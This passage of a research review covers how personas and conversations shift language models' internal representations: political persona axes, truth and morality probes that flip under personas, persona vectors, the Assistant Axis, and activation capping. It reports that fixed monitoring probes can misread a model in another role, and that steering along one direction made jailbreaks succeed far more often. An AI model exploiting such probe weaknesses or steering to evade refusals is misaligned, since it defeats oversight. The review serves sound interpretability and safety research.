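A tilt in one model could be an accident of its training, so Kozlowski and colleagues repeated the work on seven more, for a total of eight from the Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Ministral families, with 4 to 70 billion parameters. Since the two personas share most of their geometry, a direct comparison between models would mainly detect what the personas have in common. They therefore subtracted one persona from the other. For every pair of axes f and g, they computed

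$$\Delta_{fg} = \cos(\mathbf{a}_{f,\mathrm{lib}},\mathbf{a}_{g,\mathrm{lib}}) - \cos(\mathbf{a}_{f,\mathrm{con}},\mathbf{a}_{g,\mathrm{con}})$$

The 33 axes form 528 pairs, so each model yields 528 differences. Between one model and another, these differences correlate at 0.84 on average.

The models learned from similar web text, so they could agree with one another because they share a caricature of liberals and conservatives. To check, the team trained ordinary word embeddings from scratch on partisan text, with 69 million tokens for each side. The liberal collection included articles from MSNBC and *Slate*, the conservative one included articles from Breitbart and *National Review*, and both included political podcasts and campaign emails. The differences between the two embeddings correlated with the differences between the two personas at 0.64 on average across the eight models.

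This is an impressive result for a comparison between two such different kinds of system, and it is hard to explain if the persona affects only word choice. But it is weaker than it looks, because the liberal–conservative axis is in 32 of the 528 pairs and changes by far the most, so simple partisan loyalty may account for a good part of both correlations. Kozlowski and colleagues also chose the embedding settings after trying several, without preregistering them. Even at face value, a correlation of 0.64 leaves well over half the variation unexplained. They are rightly tentative in suggesting that a persona prompt "spins up" a space like the one that training on partisan text would produce.

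### Side effects of steering

All of this is compatible with the fixed-structure view if the new angles don't affect the model's answers. The activations would then contain information about what conservatives associate with hardness, but something else would determine the answer. Steering is one way to test this.

Kozlowski and Boutyline had developed the test on models without personas. They asked a model whether it associates "piano" more with "soft" or with "hard", and added the "beautiful" direction to the activations for the word "piano" while the model processed the question. The model became more likely to answer "soft". The beautiful–ugly and soft–hard axes are not perpendicular, so moving the activations along one also moves them along the other. Across all pairs of axes, this side effect tended to be larger when the cosine between the two axes was larger. The side effects were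 much smaller in the 70-billion-parameter model, where steering in general had less effect.

If a persona changes the angles between concepts, it should change the side effects of steering to match. For example, if "feminine" points partly toward "good" under the liberal persona and partly toward "bad" under the conservative one, steering toward "feminine" should make the model rate words as better under the liberal persona and worse under the conservative one. Kozlowski and colleagues tested all 1,056 pairings of a steering axis with a different rating axis, and averaged each over 1,000 words. They measured a rating as the log probability of one answer minus that of its opposite. The table gives the correlation between the side effects under each persona and the cosines from three sources.

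| Side effects under | Persona's own cosines | Assistant's cosines | Opposite persona's cosines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liberal persona | 0.59 | 0.54 | 0.44 |
| Conservative persona | 0.74 | 0.64 | 0.57 |

Each persona's own geometry predicts its side effects best, and the opposite persona's geometry predicts them worst. Differences in cosine between the personas also predict differences in side effects, with a correlation of 0.69. The opposite persona's geometry still predicts quite well, as expected if the two personas share most of their structure.

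The result shows that later layers respond to the angles, so the angles are not just an artefact of how the team computed them. It does not prove that the model uses the changed relations when no one is steering it. A "feminine" axis rebuilt under the liberal persona already contains a little of "good", so adding it will push ratings toward "good" even if the later layers work the same way under every persona. Kozlowski and colleagues also steered at the last token of the prompt, directly before the answer, whereas Kozlowski and Boutyline had steered only at the word under discussion. A stricter test would add the same vector under both personas and check whether its effects still differed.

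### Fixed probes on contested claims

The experiments described so far rebuilt the axes for each persona. Anyone who monitors a model is more likely to train a probe once and keep using it unchanged, so Kozlowski and colleagues also examined fixed probes for truth and morality.

The researchers tested truth with 9,192 uncontroversial statements drawn from Wikipedia articles, in pairs that differ by a small edit. In one pair, the first statement calls *2001: A Space Odyssey* a science fiction film and the second calls it a romantic comedy. They tested morality with 8,000 first-person actions, such as telling a supervisor truthfully that one is ill, or lying about being ill to avoid a shift. They trained three kinds of classifier without any system prompt: an ordinary linear probe, one that used eight features from a sparse autoencoder, and one that combined the model's representations of words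 such as "accurate" and "incorrect". The third kind guards against the risk that a probe has only learned a quirk of how the true statements are worded.

The truth classifiers were 94 to 99 per cent accurate on ordinary statements held back from training, and the morality classifiers were about 99 per cent accurate. Accuracy stayed high under both political personas, except that the sparse-autoencoder truth classifier fell from 97 to 88 per cent under the conservative persona.

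The results were different for contested statements. The team wrote 360 claims on subjects such as climate change and election integrity, and 300 actions on subjects such as abortion and labour unions, expecting liberals to endorse half and conservatives the other half. With no system prompt, the linear probe gave the typical liberal claim an 86 per cent probability of being true. The liberal persona raised this to 98 per cent, while the conservative persona lowered it to well below 50. All three classifiers rated the typical liberal claim as false under the conservative persona. The shift was even larger on moral questions. Depending on the classifier, the typical conservative action had a 3 to 21 per cent probability of being acceptable under the liberal persona and 67 to 97 per cent under the conservative one.

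Because the probes never changed, the statements' representations must have moved relative to them. The ordinary statements were not disturbed, as they would have been if all the representations had shifted or rotated together. The movements also took claims across the probe's boundary between true and false, whereas the mistaken beliefs of Sturgeon and colleagues' historical personas stayed on the false side.

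The probe could be detecting what the current speaker would accept rather than what is true. Liberals and conservatives agree on ordinary facts, such as that *2001* is a science fiction film, so a probe of this kind would also be stable on ordinary statements and diverge on contested ones. The results therefore don't establish that the model keeps a stable representation of truth for plain facts and abandons it for politics. The model's behaviour is consistent with the alternative reading. Many conservative claims stayed on the false side even under the conservative persona, and in conversation that persona rarely denied the reality of climate change. A better test would use plain facts that one persona rejects.

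The effect appears in other models, though less uniformly. Kozlowski and colleagues ran the linear and word-based probes on all eight models, and the gap between personas generally emerged 40 to 50 per cent of the way through the layers. One statistically significant difference was the opposite of the expected direction. In Gemma 3 4B, the linear probe rated conservative claims as less true under the conservative persona than under the liberal one.

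### Facts that invert during a conversation

A model can also take on a viewpoint gradually, without any instruction that names it. Lampinen and colleagues (January 2026) tracked how this affects factual questions in Gemma 3 27B. They wrote yes-or-no questions, balanced so that "yes" was not the right answer more often than "no". After each question they inserted first one answer and then the other as the model's reply, and recorded the activation at that word. This let them see how the model represents an answer that it would not have given itself. They trained a linear probe on general science questions and summarised its scores as a margin:

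$$\text{margin} = \sum_i \left[\phi(q_i, a_i^{+}) - \phi(q_i, a_i^{-})\right]$$

Here φ is the probe's score for an answer to question q, a⁺ is the factual answer and a⁻ is the non-factual one. The margin is positive when factual answers score higher overall and negative when non-factual answers do.

The researchers' first probe had followed the expected answer on "opposite day", so they retrained it on ordinary and opposite-day versions of each question together. The new probe had to use a direction that separates fact from falsehood whichever one the instructions require. This control is useful because the model gave the factual answer to only 12 per cent of general questions on opposite day.

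They then replayed two conversations to Gemma as though it had taken part in them. One was a published exchange about whether an AI is conscious. In the other, written by another model, an AI describes the spiritual power of chakras and ends up calling itself a god. In both cases the margin for general science questions stayed roughly the same, but the margin for questions on the conversation's topic turned negative. The table shows how often the model itself answered correctly.

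| Questions | No conversation | After consciousness conversation | After chakras conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| General facts | 99% | 95% | 95% |
| The model's identity | 90% | 87% | 63% |
| Consciousness | 86% | 36% | – |
| Chakras | 78% | – | 0% |

Questions such as whether a language model has subjective experience are a poor test of factuality, because the right answer is disputed. The conversation about chakras therefore matters more, and the inversion was just as clear there.

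The same inversion occurred when the team gave Gemma the user's side of the consciousness conversation and let it write its own replies, so the replayed script was not the cause. In another script, where two copies of a model argue over whether they are conscious, the scores swung with each turn according to which side the model was voicing. Stories had much less effect. After the model had apparently written a science fiction story about a civilisation inside the Sun, its representations of the relevant facts hardly changed, and a story about a conscious language model changed them only somewhat more. Evidently, reading or writing about an idea is not enough, and the model has to have spoken in favour of it in the conversation. However, the stories also differ from the conversations because a request for fiction already implies that the content is false.

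Lampinen and colleagues interpret the changes as role-play rather than changes in the model's knowledge or beliefs. The swings in the argument support this interpretation, because something that reverses at every turn can hardly be called a belief. In a further test that also fits, they added a final exchange to the chakras conversation, in which the user says that this has been an evaluation and the model criticises its earlier answers. The scores then moved much, but not all, of the way back toward the facts.

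Their interpretation gives only limited support to the fixed-structure view. Both describe the model as playing a role, but under the fixed-structure view its representations of facts should stay in place while it does so. In these conversations, the representations of facts about the topic moved along the one direction that the team had worked to make robust. The model may still represent those facts correctly along some other direction, or the probe may respond to consistency with what the speaker has already claimed, which the opposite-day control would not necessarily remove.

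The inversions show only that items move along a fixed direction, which is compatible with unchanged angles between concepts. The team also found a second direction, at the token before the answer, and steering along it ordinarily makes the model more likely to say "yes". After the chakras conversation, the same steering made the model more likely to say "no". Movement of individual facts wouldn't explain this reversal, so it hints at some further change. The reversal is not general, though, because steering worked as usual after the consciousness conversation.

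Larger models changed more. Gemma 3 12B showed a somewhat weaker version of the inversion, and the 4B model showed little change on either topic. Lampinen and colleagues point out that the smallest model may be worse at using a long context. That seems likely, because in Kozlowski and colleagues' study a single sentence tilted the same 4B model's liberal–conservative axis.

### Directions for character traits and truth

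Like political concepts, a model's concepts of traits such as assertiveness depend on the speaker. Researchers often extract a vector for a trait from a model in its default assistant role. *Personas Seem to Shape How Models Represent Behaviours*, a 2026 workshop paper from the machine learning conference ICML, extracts these vectors again under various personas. The vectors differ between personas in ways that are consistent across traits. The more two versions of a vector differ, the more they differ in how they steer behaviour and in how well they work as probes. This result is closer to Kozlowski and colleagues' rebuilt axes than to the fixed probes, because the directions themselves change.

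*Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (Poulis, Crovella and Terzi, 2026) found that merely adding an instruction to judge whether statements are correct shifts the direction that a truth probe learns and affects how well the probe transfers to other tasks. Some of a persona's effect on a truth probe may therefore come from the presence of an instruction rather than from the viewpoint it describes. That can't explain the opposite movements under the liberal and conservative prompts, which differ by only two words. A monitor trained on a model in its default role may give wrong readings when the model adopts another viewpoint.

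### New relations learned from a prompt

A political persona draws on associations that the model learned in training. Park, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *ICLR: In-Context Learning of Representations*, tested whether a prompt can create associations that the model did not learn in training. They placed 16 unrelated words, such as "apple", "sand" and "math", at random on a four-by-four grid. They then gave Llama 3.1 8B a long list of words produced by a random walk between neighbouring squares, without mentioning the grid.

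To see the result, they used principal components, the directions along which a set of activations varies most. After enough words, the two main components of the activations formed a recognisable grid, with neighbouring words next to each other. In a similar experiment with a ring, "apple" and "orange" were close together at layer 6, as their ordinary meanings would suggest, and on opposite sides of the ring at layer 26, as the prompt required. The team measured the fit as

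$$E = \sum_{i,j} A_{ij}\,\lVert \mathbf{h}_i - \mathbf{h}_j \rVert^2$$

where A is 1 for neighbouring words and 0 for all others, so E is small when neighbours have similar activations. E reached its minimum shortly before the model became good at predicting the next word. Park and colleagues concluded that the model reorganises its representations and that this is what lets it do the task.

Later work has weakened the second half of that conclusion. *In-context learning of representations can be explained by induction circuits*, a reply to the paper, gives a simpler account. Some attention heads, the units that make up the attention step, copy information from the previous token into the current one. Others look up what followed the current token the last time it appeared. Together they can do the task by recalling earlier pairs of tokens, without a map. Disabling the 32 heads most involved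 in looking up earlier pairs cut accuracy from about 90 per cent to 40 but left the grid intact. Disabling the 32 most involved in copying the previous token cut accuracy to about 30 per cent and destroyed the grid.

The grid, on this account, is a by-product of copying. The previous word in the list is always a neighbour, so each word's average activation picks up a little of all its neighbours. The reply demonstrates this with random vectors, to each of which it adds the mean of its neighbours' vectors:

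$$\tilde{\mathbf{e}}_i = \mathbf{e}_i + \frac{1}{|N(i)|}\sum_{j \in N(i)} \mathbf{e}_j$$

One such step is enough to produce a grid, but it doesn't explain why the grid in the real model takes many hundreds of words to form, a limitation acknowledged in the reply.

Lepori, Linzen and colleagues (2026) found a compatible result in *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context*, where they gave models a further task. After the list of words, the prompt showed examples of a rule, such as mapping each word to the one two squares below it. Four open-weight models had the grid in their activations, yet even on the small grid they applied the rule correctly only about 40 per cent of the time. When the prompt stated each word's coordinates, some exceeded 75 per cent. Lepori and colleagues call such representations inert, meaning that researchers can detect them but the model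 can't use them.

The same doubt applies to personas, but less strongly. If attention copied the same information, "speaking as a conservative", into every word, it would shift every word equally and the recomputed axes would not change. The simplest form of copying therefore can't produce the tilts that Kozlowski and colleagues found. Their steering results also tie the tilts to behaviour more closely than the grid experiments do.

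One of Park and colleagues' experiments is closer to what a persona prompt has to do, because it gave the model a new structure that conflicted with one it had already learned. They shuffled the days of the week, which the model arranges in a circle, into a different ring. With enough context, the model followed the new ring accurately. The old circle remained in the first two principal components and the new ring appeared in the third and fourth, so the model had added the new relations without overwriting the old ones.

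## The view that contexts share one set of directions and add components of their own

On the shared-core view, personas and languages mostly work as the shuffled days of the week did, by adding new components to directions that the model keeps using. For a concept s in a context e,

$$\mathbf{v}_{s,e} = \mathbf{u}_s + \mathbf{w}_{s,e}$$

where u is the shared direction and w is what the context adds. If w were always negligible, the fixed-structure view would be right. If w were large and different for every concept, the angles between concepts would change and the shared part would explain little. A great deal therefore depends on how large w is and what it does.

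The best argument that contexts share a large part of their representations comes from steering. Researchers can compute a direction for sycophancy from one batch of prompts and add it to the activations while the model answers unrelated questions. If the model then flatters the user whatever the subject, its later layers must respond to that direction in much the same way each time. If the model represented sycophancy differently in each context, the added vector should have no useful effect in a new context, or should make the text incoherent.

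### Persona vectors

A persona vector is a direction of this kind for a character trait. Chen, Arditi and colleagues introduced the method in *Persona Vectors* (2025), and later studies follow the same steps. Researchers write pairs of instructions, one asking for the trait and one for its opposite, and the model answers the same questions under both. A second model scores how strongly each answer shows the trait, and the researchers discard answers that don't fit their instruction. The persona vector is the difference in means between the two sets of remaining answers. *Neural Transparency* (2025) did this for Llama 3.2 3B with five pairs of instructions per trait and 400 responses. *PERSONA* (2026) found that vectors still steered Llama 3 8B when different language models had written the instructions, so the result doesn't depend on one writer's wording.

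Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, write the steering step as

$$\mathbf{h}_\ell \leftarrow \mathbf{h}_\ell + c\,\mu_\ell\,\frac{\mathbf{v}_\ell}{\lVert \mathbf{v}_\ell\rVert}$$

where μ is the typical length of an activation at that layer, so c is the strength of the push as a fraction of that length. The same vector can also serve as a gauge, read in the same way as a linear probe, and the reading should rise when a prompt brings out the trait.

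They directly tested whether a vector works outside the context it came from. They extracted three "evil" vectors from OLMo-3 7B, an open model, one each from descriptions, dialogues and narratives about a character called Alex. They then used each vector to steer all three kinds of text. Without steering, the text scored between 1.3 and 1.9 out of 100 for evil. The table shows how much each vector added.

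| Vector extracted from | Steering descriptions | Steering dialogues | Steering narratives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Descriptions | +11.2 | +21.5 | +6.7 |
| Dialogues | +8.8 | +18.8 | +3.7 |
| Narratives | +7.7 | +25.5 | +5.8 |

The effect of steering depends more on the kind of text being steered than on the kind the vector came from, and the narrative vector works better on dialogues than the dialogue vector does. One would expect this if all three vectors pointed in roughly the same direction. However, the effects are modest, and the smallest, that of the dialogue vector on narratives, could be due to chance.

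The directions also last through training. Moskvoretskii and colleagues extracted vectors for four traits from 17 snapshots of OLMo-3 taken during pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Usable vectors appeared after 0.22 per cent of pretraining, although the humour vector had little effect until much later. Vectors from early snapshots could still steer the finished chat model. Most of these results held in a second model, Apertus 8B, but its early "evil" vectors had almost no effect on the chat version.

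This persistence makes steering weaker evidence for a shared direction. The earliest vectors worked even though their cosine with the vectors for the same traits at the end of pretraining was only about 0.3, an angle of more than 70 degrees. A vector that steers successfully in a new context therefore has something in common with the direction the model uses there, but the two can be mostly different.

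Steering also fails to clearly strengthen many traits. Zeng, Emami and Choi (2026), in *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist*, tested 53 traits on Qwen 3 8B and on gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI. Steering clearly raised 28 traits in Qwen and 18 in gpt-oss. Most of the others were already so strong without steering that they had little room to increase, so they aren't evidence either way. When Zeng and colleagues added two vectors to Qwen at once, some pairs interfered, and both traits were much weaker than when steered alone. The simple addition that the shared-core view suggests is therefore only an approximation.

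Extracting a vector for "evil" from gpt-oss failed because the model refused to write any evil answers. A vector taken from a fine-tuned copy still produced evil behaviour in the original, so the original could evidently respond to the direction even though no instruction had brought it out.

### Roles in a common space

Lu and colleagues extended the method from single traits to whole characters. They had Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B each play 275 roles. Five system prompts and 240 questions gave 1,200 responses per role. A second model judged whether each response was fully in character, partly so or not at all. Lu and colleagues then computed separate vectors for full and partial performances, for a total of 377 to 463 vectors per model.

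Principal component analysis showed that the roles differ in surprisingly few ways, with 4 to 19 components, depending on the model, accounting for 70 per cent of the variation among them. The leading component runs from characters such as the bard and the ghost to the evaluator and the consultant, and the roles' positions on it correlated at more than 0.92 between any two models. The default assistant is close to the evaluator and consultant end of this component but near the middle of the others. Lu and colleagues separately computed the Assistant Axis by comparing the default assistant with the average role, and its cosine similarity with the leading component is above 0.71 in the middle layer of each model. The remaining components are less similar across models.

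Steering a model along the axis changes how completely it takes on a role. When Qwen was told to be a debugger and asked its name, it ordinarily replied that it was Qwen, a language model. After being steered away from the assistant end, it replied that it was Alex Carter, a software developer with over a decade of experience. Stronger steering in that direction often produced mystical or theatrical prose. Steering toward the assistant end made the models less likely to give harmful answers to jailbreaks, here prompts that use a role to get around a model's safety training. Without steering, these jailbreaks succeeded 65 to 89 per cent of the time.

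A gentler version, activation capping, intervenes only when the model has moved too far from the assistant:

$$\mathbf{h} \leftarrow \mathbf{h} - \mathbf{v}\cdot\min(\langle \mathbf{h},\mathbf{v}\rangle - \tau,\ 0)$$

The angle brackets denote the activation's projection onto the axis v. The formula raises any projection below the floor τ to τ and leaves the rest unchanged. Capping activations in 8 layers of Qwen or 16 of Llama cut harmful responses by almost 60 per cent without lowering overall scores on four tests of ability. One fixed direction per layer achieved this across 1,100 combinations of jailbreak and question, which is good evidence that very different roles have something in common internally.

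A model's position on the axis also shifts during a conversation. In simulated chats of up to 15 turns, requests for code or editing kept all three models near the assistant end, while emotional disclosures and questions about the model's own nature drew them away. The content of the user's latest message predicted 53 to 77 per cent of the variation in the next reply's position, but only about 10 per cent of the variation in how far that position had moved since the previous reply. The position seems to depend mainly on what the user has just said, which fits the idea that a context adds a component that fades when the context changes.

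### What a common space leaves untested

A role vector is an average over the answers to 240 questions, so it captures the overall shift a role causes but loses effects that are specific to one concept. A liberal and a conservative role could therefore have similar vectors and still relate tradition to goodness in opposite ways. Distance along the Assistant Axis is also a poor measure of a role's character, since the angel and the demon are about equally far from the assistant but the demon gives more harmful answers.

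The main result is that so few principal components are needed and that the leading one is so similar in different models. Finding common dimensions isn't a result in itself, because principal components exist for any set of vectors. In ordinary chat, these dimensions account for only 19 to 34 per cent of the variation in the models' activations. Lu and colleagues suggest that the rest reflects content and syntax, but it would also include changes to particular concepts.

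Researchers who use persona vectors or the Assistant Axis assume that a direction computed once means the same thing in every context. They don't test this by extracting the direction again for each one, as the workshop paper on trait vectors did. Lu and colleagues themselves think the assistant persona is probably not a single linear direction.

### Where a persona enters the computation

Different contexts could use the same parts of the model as well as the same directions. In *Dissecting Persona-Driven Reasoning in Language Models via Activation Patching*, Poonia and Jain (2025) looked for the layers that handle persona information in three models of 1 to 3 billion parameters. The models answered multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects under personas such as "Asian student", "good student" and "bad student". For each of ten pairs of personas, they picked questions that a model got right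 as one persona and wrong as the other. They then copied activations from the correct run into the incorrect one, one component at a time, and measured how much the model's score for the right answer rose relative to its average score for the four options.

In Llama 3.2 1B, the gains were consistently largest for the early MLP layers (1 to 3) and for the attention layers just past the middle (9 to 11). In the first MLP layer, patching only the word that named the persona worked nearly as well as patching the whole prompt. Poonia and Jain conclude that early layers build the meaning of the persona at that word and the middle attention layers carry it to where the model produces its answer.

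The early part of this result is nearly guaranteed, because the two prompts differ only in the persona word, and replacing the activation at that word in the first layer is almost the same as replacing the word itself. The middle layers are more informative. The same few layers mattered for personas defined by race and by ability, and their depth fits Kozlowski and colleagues' finding that partisan differences emerge about halfway through a model. But the same layers can carry very different information for different personas. The effects were also small. Negative personas such as the "bad student" lowered the probability of the correct answer by only 0.0027 on average compared with positive ones.

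### Ten values with and without a prompt

A stricter test of the shared-core view is to extract a direction for the same concept in each of two contexts and compare the two directions. Han, Lim and colleagues (2026) did this for values in *Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression*. A model asked how to earn more might recommend ambition by default, or because its system prompt describes it as valuing achievement. They call the first intrinsic and the second prompted.

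They took their values from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz, whose 1992 theory distinguishes ten that occur across cultures: achievement, benevolence, conformity, hedonism, power, security, self-direction, stimulation, tradition and universalism. Schwartz arranged them in a circle, with compatible values such as benevolence and universalism next to each other and conflicting ones such as benevolence and achievement on opposite sides.

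Han and colleagues collected 26,334 opening messages from real conversations with chatbots. Their main model, Qwen 2.5 7B, answered them once with no system prompt and once with a system prompt that named and defined a value. GPT-4o-mini sorted the answers by whether they expressed the value, and its labels matched those of human annotators on 91.5 per cent of a sample of 300. The value vector for each value and condition is the difference in means between the answers that expressed the value and those that didn't.

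The intrinsic and prompted vectors for a value overlap. To find out what each has that the other lacks, the team subtracted from each vector its projection onto the other:

$$\mathbf{v}_{\mathrm{prompt}\perp\mathrm{int}} = \mathbf{v}_{\mathrm{prompt}} - \frac{\langle \mathbf{v}_{\mathrm{prompt}},\mathbf{v}_{\mathrm{int}}\rangle}{\langle \mathbf{v}_{\mathrm{int}},\mathbf{v}_{\mathrm{int}}\rangle}\,\mathbf{v}_{\mathrm{int}}$$

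This removed 32 to 73 per cent of the prompted vectors' length. The cosines between the paired vectors are 0.32 to 0.73 if that percentage is the length of the removed component, or 0.73 to 0.96 if it is the reduction in the vectors' length. Either range is far above what chance would produce, since this model's activations have 3,584 dimensions.

They also computed a shared axis for each pair of vectors with a singular value decomposition. When the two vectors are equally long and have a positive cosine, this amounts to adding and subtracting them:

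$$\mathbf{u}_{\mathrm{shared}} \propto \mathbf{v}_{\mathrm{int}}+\mathbf{v}_{\mathrm{prompt}},\qquad \mathbf{u}_{\mathrm{int}} \propto \mathbf{v}_{\mathrm{int}}-\mathbf{v}_{\mathrm{prompt}},\qquad \mathbf{u}_{\mathrm{prompt}} = -\mathbf{u}_{\mathrm{int}}$$

The arithmetic produces a shared axis for any two vectors, even unrelated ones, so it matters whether that axis has any effect in the model.

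One way to check this view is to look at individual neurons. Each neuron in an MLP layer adds a fixed vector to the residual stream, scaled by how active the neuron is. Han and colleagues selected the neurons whose vectors contributed most to the plane spanned by the two value vectors, and classified each by whether it pointed within 30 degrees of the shared, intrinsic or prompted axis. Shared neurons outnumbered each of the other groups at every threshold they tried. Amplifying the shared neurons raised Qwen's scores on a values questionnaire by 1.44 points on a six-point scale, compared with 0.86 for prompted-only neurons and 0.39 for intrinsic-only ones.

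It is less clear what these neurons represent. Only 5 to 9 per cent of the selected neurons had a recognisable connection to values. Some of the automatic descriptions fit well, such as that of a shared neuron for tradition that responds to religious practices, but one of the intrinsic-only neurons for tradition responds to the word "standard".

### Steering values in five languages

The questionnaire was Schwartz's own, in which respondents rate how similar they are to each person described. The team steered Qwen 2.5 7B in five languages using vectors extracted from English responses. The table shows the average change across the ten values. The last column is for free-form answers, which a second model scored from 0 to 10.

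| Vector | English | Chinese | Spanish | French | Korean | Average | Free-form average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intrinsic | +1.86 | +1.37 | +2.13 | +2.05 | +1.29 | +1.74 | +0.98 |
| Prompted | +2.44 | +1.49 | +2.71 | +2.46 | +1.95 | +2.21 | +1.04 |
| Intrinsic, overlap removed | +0.23 | +0.56 | +0.87 | +1.28 | −0.58 | +0.47 | +0.48 |
| Prompted, overlap removed | +1.31 | +0.99 | +1.96 | +1.89 | +1.96 | +1.62 | +0.52 |

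The English vectors work in all five languages, so much of what they capture is not specific to English. Model size seems to matter, because the same procedure lowered the Korean scores by about 1.6 points in the 1.5-billion-parameter version of Qwen.

On the questionnaire, the prompted vector keeps almost three quarters of its effect after the part it shares with the intrinsic vector is removed, while the intrinsic vector keeps about a quarter. Han and colleagues take this as a sign that prompting adds something of its own. In free-form answers, though, both keep about half, so the part found only in the prompted vector seems especially effective at changing questionnaire answers.

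The vectors also affect choices outside questionnaires. In MACHIAVELLI, a benchmark of text-based games, the prompted power vector increased power-seeking by 11 per cent and the intrinsic one increased it by 7 per cent. Both benevolence vectors reduced it by about 3 per cent.

The evidence that the shared axes reproduce Schwartz's circle is much weaker. Han and colleagues measured how well the ten axes fit the theoretical circle, with 1 as a perfect fit. In Qwen 2.5 7B, the axes scored 0.29 and random directions scored 0.23. In Llama 3.1 8B, the scores were nearly equal, at 0.254 and 0.247. The axes fit the four broader groups of values better, at 0.6 to 0.7, but random directions also reach 0.53 to 0.56. The shared axes do steer values, but outside one model there is little evidence that they are arranged as the theory predicts.

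### What each context adds

To isolate what a prompt adds, the team subtracted the intrinsic vector for each value from the prompted one. The ten differences point in similar directions, with an average cosine of 0.476, and their mean accounts for 48 to 68 per cent of the variation among them. So roughly half of what a value prompt adds is the same, whether the value is hedonism or conformity.

Steering along this common direction made models far more likely to comply with harmful requests. The team gave them jailbreak prompts and counted a request as successful if any of nine system prompts worked. On one benchmark, success rose from 13 to 96 per cent for Llama 3.1 8B and from 27 to 89 per cent for Qwen 2.5 7B. The team writes that the prompted parts act like direct control by instructions.

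Tests on harmless instructions fit that description less well. When the prompt specified the gender of a person in a sentence to be translated, steering raised Llama's accuracy from 46 to 52 per cent. On a set of simple checkable instructions, such as including a keyword or keeping to a length, the same steering cut Llama's accuracy from 30 to 15 per cent, while Qwen 2.5 7B gained about two points. Steering along a general direction for obedience should not halve Llama's accuracy at following instructions, so "less refusal" may be a better name for much of what the direction does, at least in Llama.

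Answers steered with the intrinsic-only part use more varied language. With the overlap removed, 40 per cent of the two-word sequences in intrinsically steered answers were distinct, compared with 20 per cent for prompted steering. With the full vectors, the figures were 36 and 34 per cent. Answers steered toward achievement often contained "work" and "project" under the intrinsic vector, and "achievement" and "goals" under the prompted one. Naming the value in the prompt doesn't fully explain the narrower vocabulary, since prompts that described ambitious behaviour without using the word still gave vectors with the same tendency. But the intrinsic-only part also does little to change the values that the model expresses, so its answers may be more varied partly because they are nearly unsteered.

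### Obedience or another set of values

The prompted vectors contain something like obedience partly because of how Han and colleagues built them. Each vector is the difference between two averages, one over responses that expressed a value and one over responses that didn't. The model had been told to prioritise the value in both cases, so the responses that expressed it were also the ones that followed the instruction. The difference therefore mixes the value with compliance, whichever value is chosen.

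The value-specific remainder also looks like a more insistent statement of the same value, rather than a rival set of values. When the team converted the prompted-only vectors into the words they make more likely, many were names for the value itself, often in other languages. About 20 per cent of the top words weren't English, compared with 2 per cent for the intrinsic vectors. The top words for conformity included the Chinese words for harmony and order. The axes for the differences between intrinsic and prompted vectors also showed no trace of Schwartz's circle, but this is weak evidence because the shared axes barely show it either.

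A component that all prompted concepts share can still change the angles between them. Take two perpendicular directions of length 1 and add to both the same vector of length k, perpendicular to each. Their cosine rises from 0 to

$$\frac{k^2}{1+k^2}$$

which is 0.2 for k = 0.5 and 0.5 for k = 1. The concepts now look related only because both carry the mark of an instruction. Something like this may have happened when Han and colleagues compared their vectors with persona vectors for altruism and forgiveness, which also come from prompted responses.

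| Value vector | Cosine with altruism | Cosine with forgiveness |
|---|---|---|
| Intrinsic benevolence | 0.31 | 0.37 |
| Prompted benevolence | 0.42 | 0.39 |
| Intrinsic power | 0.03 | −0.21 |
| Prompted power | 0.23 | 0.09 |

All four cosines are higher for the prompted vectors, and the increase is largest for power. Prompting probably adds a common component to the vectors, since it seems unlikely that telling a model to value power makes its idea of power more forgiving. Anyone who compares angles with and without a persona could mistake the effect of this component for a reorganisation of concepts.

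The form of the instruction can't explain the opposite tilts that Kozlowski and colleagues found under their two political personas, because it was the same for both. Those tilts require components that vary by both concept and persona. Han and colleagues' prompts were unlikely to produce such components, because each prompt asks for a single value by name.

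## Why studies of personas reach different answers

In one study, a truth probe still classified a Victorian naturalist's errors as false after the model was given a full paragraph of instructions. In another, a six-word instruction changed the classification of political claims from true to false. These results may not conflict, because the studies may have measured different things and their designs differ in several ways that could matter. The table compares the historical personas used by Sturgeon and colleagues, the political personas used by Kozlowski and colleagues, and the roles that Lampinen and colleagues had a model take on during a conversation. Kozlowski and colleagues ran separate experiments on word axes and truth probes.

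| | Historical personas | Political personas, word axes | Political personas, truth probes | Roles in conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Content | Errors of past eras, settled today | 9,493 common words | Contested political claims | AI consciousness (disputed) and chakras (mostly settled) |
| Token | Last token of the statement | Last token before the reply | Last token before the reply | The supplied "Yes" or "No" |
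| Probe or axis | Fixed for prompts, refitted after fine-tuning | Rebuilt under each persona | Fixed | Fixed, trained partly on "opposite day" |
| Persona | A paragraph about a person and an era | One sentence naming a party | One sentence naming a party | Built up over several exchanges |
| Model size (parameters) | 8 and 70 billion | 4 to 70 billion | 4 to 70 billion | Mainly 27 billion |
| Result | Errors stay on the false side | Angles between axes change | Claims cross the boundary | Answers on the topic invert |

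### Size, strength and subject matter

Model size can't explain the disagreement. The historical and political studies both included a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, and the political axes tilted similarly in that model and in smaller ones. Lampinen and colleagues found larger changes in larger models, so based on size alone, we would expect big shifts in the historical study too.

A weak persona is not the explanation either. A judge model rated the prompted Llama's open-ended answers only 59 out of 100 for how well they fitted the character, and fine-tuning raised the rating to 87 but barely widened the protection gap. The kind of persona may matter more than its strength. Conservatives and liberals write a great deal in their own voice about current disputes, whereas most modern text that mentions the luminiferous aether treats it as a discarded theory. A model has therefore probably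 trained on far more sincere conservative prose than sincere aether physics. No study has tested this by comparing both kinds of persona.

Contested claims also cross a probe's boundary more easily because they start near it. Without a persona, the typical liberal claim had an 86 per cent probability of being true, which is only 1.8 in log-odds, the scale on which a linear probe adds up its evidence. The liberal persona raised this to 3.9. A shift of the same size down from 1.8 would take the claim across the boundary at zero.

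The historical errors did not start very far from the midpoint, though. On the scale from false (0) to true (1), the errors that each persona believed began at about 0.38, which is 0.12 below the midpoint, and fine-tuning moved them 0.05. Settled subject matter doesn't guarantee stability either, since the answers about chakras inverted while those about general science stayed in place. Whether the role has a stake in the claim is a more useful distinction, but it doesn't explain why the Darwin and chakras results differ, because Darwin had a stake in the aether.

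### Fixed and refitted directions

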